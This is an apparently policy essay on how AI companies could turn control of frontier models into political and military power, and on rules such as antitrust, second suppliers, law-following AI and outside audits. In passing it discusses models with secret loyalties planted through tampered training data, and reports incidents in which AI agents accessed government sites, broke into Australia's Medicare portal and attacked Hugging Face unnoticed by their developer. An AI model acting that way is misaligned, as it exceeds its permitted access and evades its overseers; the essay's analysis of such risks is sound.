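Demichelis is right that an institution can break Walzer's rule without any company gaining power over it. A hospital that fully controlled its model could still favour patients for reasons unrelated to medical need. But his argument is about combining data across domains, not using one skill in several. A model can program for both a bank and an army without using any fact about the bank's customers in the army's decisions. He also stretches Walzer's theory by treating a predictive fact as one of its goods. In Walzer's cases, people use something they hold to command something else, whereas the video-game player commands nothing and is at a disadvantage.

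The denial of autonomy isn't inevitable either. Demichelis writes that the software will draw such correlations if people don't prevent it, which implies that they can. A lender, for example, can leave gaming habits out of the data. Demichelis doesn't want to forbid every connection, because science advances by joining facts that people had kept apart, as James Clerk Maxwell did with electricity and magnetism.

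A general-purpose model makes the objection more serious than it was for the systems Demichelis describes. Its training mixes text from every domain, so removing a single column of data cannot guarantee that the association is gone. A model that ranks job applications might react to a turn of phrase that it associates with poverty. The employer can test for this by changing one detail at a time and comparing the rankings, but only for details that someone thinks to test. The employer therefore needs both authority over the model and a way to find out which standard it is applying.

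### The company at the gate

Barriers can also add to the power they are meant to contain, because at present the company usually decides what a filter removes, which modules are on and who gets the less restricted model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access to Mythos Preview. Some governments were among those that needed Anthropic's permission. In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to a group that had begun with about 50. The newcomers reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

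The power extends to the market for security services, because an AI company decides which security firms can offer the strongest tools and can withdraw permission later. A firm that has access for its own protection needs separate approval to use the model for clients' security work. In October Anthropic was reviewing such services but was not yet accepting applications for products that clients could operate themselves. There may be good safety reasons for this, since each product could pass the capability to people nobody has checked. An AI company can also decide who gets free access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects secure their software.

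Control over training data is a less visible form of power. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety techniques, argues that filtering lets whoever controls it suppress information selectively. A filter that can remove the details of a virus can also remove a historical event that a government wants forgotten. Users would find this omission harder to detect than a refusal, because a model that never learned of the event has no reason to refuse questions about it. Someone who tampers with public data could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

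This does not make open access the better choice. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it would have given up its power to choose which defenders got the model, but attackers would have had it too while thousands of serious flaws were still unfixed. By the standards Lazar proposes, the company may have used its power for a good end without having the authority to decide alone.

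The US government now helps Anthropic review every organisation that applies for the highest level of access. This gives an elected government some say in a decision the company would otherwise make alone. It helps a foreign hospital or power company much less, because the applicant now needs approval from both a company its country can't regulate and a government its country didn't elect.

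## Rules that would limit the conversion

If developers can't remove a model's military and political uses without spoiling it for office work, any limit has to apply to the people who control the model. A legislature could prevent companies from becoming irreplaceable, limit the power their wealth and contracts give them outside the market, stop them from keeping their best models for themselves, or require that models refuse unlawful orders. Most of these rules need a state to enforce them, so some proposals also limit what a government can do with the power it gains.

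### Keeping suppliers replaceable

Antitrust officials can block mergers and sue companies that shut out rivals, but courts work far more slowly than AI companies. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and got a remedy only in September 2025, whereas a lead in AI models typically lasts weeks. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he did bar exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine or its AI app Gemini, which made it harder for Google to use its search monopoly to win the market for AI apps.

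Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman favour rules that apply before anyone has to prove misconduct. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds AI concentrated within and across the layers of the industry. Structural separation would stop a firm that rents out data centres from also owning a model developer, or a model developer from owning the hospital software that runs on its models. A sector regulator would enforce it. The case for separation is clearest in cloud computing, where Amazon has 29 per cent of revenue, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*. The American Prospect describes a plan for the cloud by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who thinks opaque pricing and high switching costs have weakened competition. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*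 proposes combining separation with neutrality rules that would stop a provider from favouring some customers over others.

Some American railways once owned coal mines and could treat rival mines badly. In 1906 Congress tried to separate transport from production by barring railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, but in 1909 the Supreme Court let them carry coal from companies whose shares they owned. A similar rule for AI would have to cover investments and long-term contracts as well as outright ownership.

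Separating cloud companies from AI developers would make it harder for developers to raise money, because cloud companies have helped to fund both Anthropic and OpenAI. A strict rule might have left customers with fewer developers to choose from. In *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania himself suggests that rising costs are pushing AI towards a market that only one or a few firms can serve. Defenders of separation can answer that it doesn't require many firms in each layer. Governments often let one company run a local electricity grid but make it serve everyone on equal terms. Cloud companies could also lend money to developers without controlling them, though the history of the coal railways suggests that regulators would have to watch these loans closely.

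Governments could also build public data centres and give universities, hospitals and small developers time on them. Few countries could match the industry's spending, but a public service wouldn't need to train the best model. It could run a good open-weight model that hospitals could switch to if their supplier withdrew. The government would have to guarantee access by law, because otherwise it could cut hospitals off just as a private supplier could.

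### Limiting political spending

Companies would still spend money on politics if they faced more competition. A cap on that spending would attack what Walzer calls dominance, because it would stop companies from turning money earned in the market into influence over elections. But since 1976 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to limit what people give to candidates, not what they spend independently, and *Citizens United* extended that freedom to companies. Capping the super PACs' spending would therefore require a constitutional amendment or for the Court to change its mind.

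Other democracies have decided differently. Britain limits spending by candidates, parties and outside campaigners, and bans paid political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the advertising ban in 2013, but only by nine votes to eight, so the free-speech objection is a serious one even where such limits are lawful.

A narrower US rule bars companies from giving money to candidates, parties or political committees while they hold federal contracts. The Federal Election Commission has applied the ban to gifts to super PACs. This limits conversion because it stops a company from using political donations to win public business. The ban doesn't cover executives' own money. Congress could probably limit executives' gifts to candidates too, as Connecticut does for people who run companies with state contracts, but it probably could not stop a gift like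 Greg Brockman's to a super PAC.

Enforcement is also weak. The commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes, so either party's commissioners can block action against its donors. Money that can't go to a campaign can still pay for lobbyists and think tanks. Another approach is to give citizens more to spend on campaigns rather than limit what companies spend. Seattle sends residents vouchers they can give to candidates for city office. Vouchers don't restrict anyone's speech, but they would have to be very large to offset spending of $27 million in a single House primary.

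### Buying from more than one supplier

Governments have much more freedom to regulate how they buy AI than how companies campaign. A procurement law could forbid exclusive terms and require at least two approved suppliers for any system a ministry can't do without. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The legislature's auditors could check that the second supplier was able to take over.

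A second supplier costs money, and its model may be worse. The US Air Force accepted the cost in 1984, when it split its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney after years of trouble with Pratt's engine. But the Pentagon cancelled the F-35 fighter's alternative engine in 2011 to save money, and the aircraft still has only one engine maker. A backup is usually the easiest thing for a ministry to give up when it is under pressure to cut spending, which is a reason to require a second supplier by law.

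Two suppliers can also protect an army against secret loyalties if both models must approve an attack. Suppose that each supplier's model has a 2 per cent chance of secretly serving its maker. A plotter would need both models to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 0.02², or 0.04 per cent, if the two risks are unrelated. The risks would be linked, and the chance higher, if both developers had trained on the same tampered data. If the army instead ran half its drones on each model, the chance that at least one model is disloyal would rise to 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent, although a plotter would probably control only half the drones. Joint approval would be too slow for missile defence, so it suits decisions that can wait a few minutes.

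The same law could protect suppliers from the state. A ministry that dislikes a company's terms should be free to buy elsewhere, but not to threaten the company's unrelated customers, as Pete Hegseth did with Anthropic's.

### Selling what the company uses itself

Competition and procurement rules do little against a company that keeps its best model private. Cotra considered trying to keep several companies at the same level, but she thinks this would be hard to engineer and that a tighter race would leave less room for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally.

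The rule would directly reduce exclusive access. If a company used a new model to speed up its research, its rivals could rent the model and speed up theirs. Public bodies could use it to test the company's other products and build defences. Outsiders would also learn what the model could do.

In April 2026, though, such a rule would have required Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to anyone, including attackers, or to stop using it. Stopping might sometimes be right, since a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell may not be safe as its only user either. But Anthropic and its partners were using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, and stopping would have ended that work.

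Restricting sales to vetted buyers would reduce the danger, provided an independent body chose the buyers. A company that chose them itself could exclude its rivals and critics. The law could also let a company use an unsold model for safety testing and repairs, but not for developing its next model or planning its business. Inspectors would struggle to apply this distinction, because testing a model and improving it are often the same work.

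Cotra's worry about racing also applies to her proposal, because a company whose rivals can rent its best model has less time to investigate a problem before a release. The rule is therefore harder to defend now, while rivals usually catch up anyway, than it would be once AI does most AI research and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. A legislature could pass the rule in advance and have it take effect then, if legislators could agree on how to tell when AI is doing most AI research.

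The rule would also have to stop companies from selling access in name only. A company could run a million copies of a model for itself and rent out ten thousand, or set a price nobody could pay. The rule would need to cover both price and computing power, so regulators would have to decide how a private company divides its chips.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and adopt internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do otherwise. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the legal side of this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that an AI agent should be loyal to the people it works for only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It should refuse an illegal order, as an official or a soldier should. The core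 of what it must obey would be criminal and constitutional law, not every minor regulation, so an agent could help a president draft an order but could not help him ignore an election.

Requiring AI agents to follow the law would restore some of the protection that people who can refuse orders have always provided. It would also partly answer the complaint that nobody elected AI executives, because legislatures make the laws that the agents would follow.

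However, law is an imperfect guide to abuses of power. Some steps towards seizing power are legal, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law first. What the law requires is also often unclear. An agent that refused whenever it had doubts would be useless. But an agent that deferred to the government's own lawyers would have helped the National Security Agency collect Americans' telephone records under the government's secret interpretation of the law.

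Companies' own rules could prevent abuses that the law allows. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that the company uses in training Claude, forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, rules out using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. But each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic also says that its constitution is for general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. This matters because a private model that only executives could use would be more dangerous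 than a public one.

Governments may also resist such rules. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating its design, which helped the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. A model that refused only illegal orders would still satisfy a contract for "all lawful uses", but the Pentagon would probably want its own lawyers to decide which orders were illegal. Congress could settle this by requiring models in military use to follow a published body of law and having a court make the final decision on disputed refusals.

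### Checking the developer's word

Cotra thinks both her proposals require a third party to verify compliance. A published rule shows how a company says it trains its models. Outsiders who can only question the finished model may miss a secret loyalty, and they can't tell whether the company uses a stronger model in private.

Companies also miss incidents or withhold them. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. OpenAI had not noticed. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that an agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It then left the case off a list of incidents it published alongside its own reporting rules.

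A proper check would start with the training data and the records of each training run, which could show how a loyalty entered the model. The verifier would also need logs of internal use to find out whether a company was relying on a model it does not sell. An army would need to confirm that it had received the version the verifier examined. It could do this by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a model's parameters that change if anyone alters them.

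Verifiers can come to depend on the companies they inspect. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI could have made the investigation much harder by refusing to help, though this doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong. It would be safer for the state to select verifiers and pay them through a public levy on developers, and for the law to give them access that a company could not cut off. The state could then put pressure on the verifiers instead, so the legislature should probably have a say in choosing them.

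### Giving other branches their own access

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the US executive branch a month of access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, a group of advocates wrote in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government must publish its confidential framework for this access.

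Early access helps the government prepare for dangerous models, but when only the executive has it, Congress and the courts must rely on the executive's account of what the models can do. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, which could include courts and legislatures. A congressional committee with its own access could search millions of spending records for a hidden programme, or test whether a model in military use would obey an unlawful order. Judges with access could examine a government's technical claims without relying on its experts.

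Giving more people access to the model increases the risk of a leak, and a majority party might use the committee's model to prepare its election campaign. Congress could still have access if staff used the model through a secure service that kept records, without ever holding its parameters, and if the opposition had the same rights as the majority. The greater difficulty is that an administration might persuade a company to cut off the administration's critics, so Congress would need a legal right to the service and its own money to pay for it.

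### Oversight by several democracies

A country's courts and legislature can check only its own government, and people elsewhere would still depend on a foreign state and its companies. Dario Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would favour some form of oversight or joint governance by a combination of elected governments. He was less sure about handing the technology over to those governments.

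This kind of arrangement could make it harder for one president to take control of the best models, because the other governments could refuse. But no public has authorised it, and Amodei has no standing to choose which governments should belong. He has written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027, but he expects the arrangement to take years, and his company would keep making the decisions in the meantime.

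Parliaments could provide the missing authority by ratifying a treaty, but getting countries to agree would be harder. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Democracies trust one another more than those two governments did, but the United States would still have to give up part of an advantage it now holds alone, and a group of democracies would have no authority over Chinese companies.

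### The laws and promises of December 2026

| Rule | Main duties | Who can enforce it | Limit on conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | Nobody outside the company | None |
| EU AI Act | Safety duties for the largest models; other duties that depend on use | European Commission and national authorities | Partial, on elections and manipulation |
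| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety plans, yearly audits, reports on internal use | State attorney general | Indirect, through the reports |
| California SB 813 | A state system for approving auditors | State agency, over the auditors | None |

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and imposes no new regulatory requirements. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the ceremony but didn't sign. The accord therefore doesn't cover Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, or Palantir, a major military software supplier.

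The accord's signatories promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board check that the monitoring works. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audits or can punish a company for a bad one. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which Mark Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step". The commitments may well improve safety, but a company could keep all of them while funding campaigns, signing exclusive military contracts and reserving its best model for its executives.

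The administration has since added some pressure. In October its Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own standards body. The accord could also gain some legal weight without a new law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can shape what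 people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to Walzer's approach because many of its duties depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring, education or justice. It bans some manipulative techniques and classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, though the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where conversion may matter most. It also regulates each use separately, so a company that met every requirement could still become the main supplier to a country's hospitals, schools and courts.

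Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI safety law, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and yearly audits begin in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the larger Illinois penalty. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure and leaves others to judge the models.

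The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show how a safety law differs from a limit on power. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A chief executive who personally directed a model to hack a legislature would be supervising it, so the attack might fall outside the definition. A model with a secret loyalty could fall within the definition if it escaped the control of the army using it, but only after great harm or a clear risk of it. The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

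One provision of the Act is relevant to exclusive access. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state would therefore learn something about models that no customer has seen. The summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so the public would not learn what they contain. The Act also does not require a company to share such a model with anyone.

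California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI models. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one. Developers still have a reason to seek audits, because a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm from a model, though it need not treat the audit as decisive. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors. Better auditors would make Cotra's proposals easier to enforce if a legislature adopted them.

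Congress may go further in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits when AI helps to build new models with little human involvement. Those audits could warn the government that one company was pulling far ahead, but would not stop it. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the end of November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
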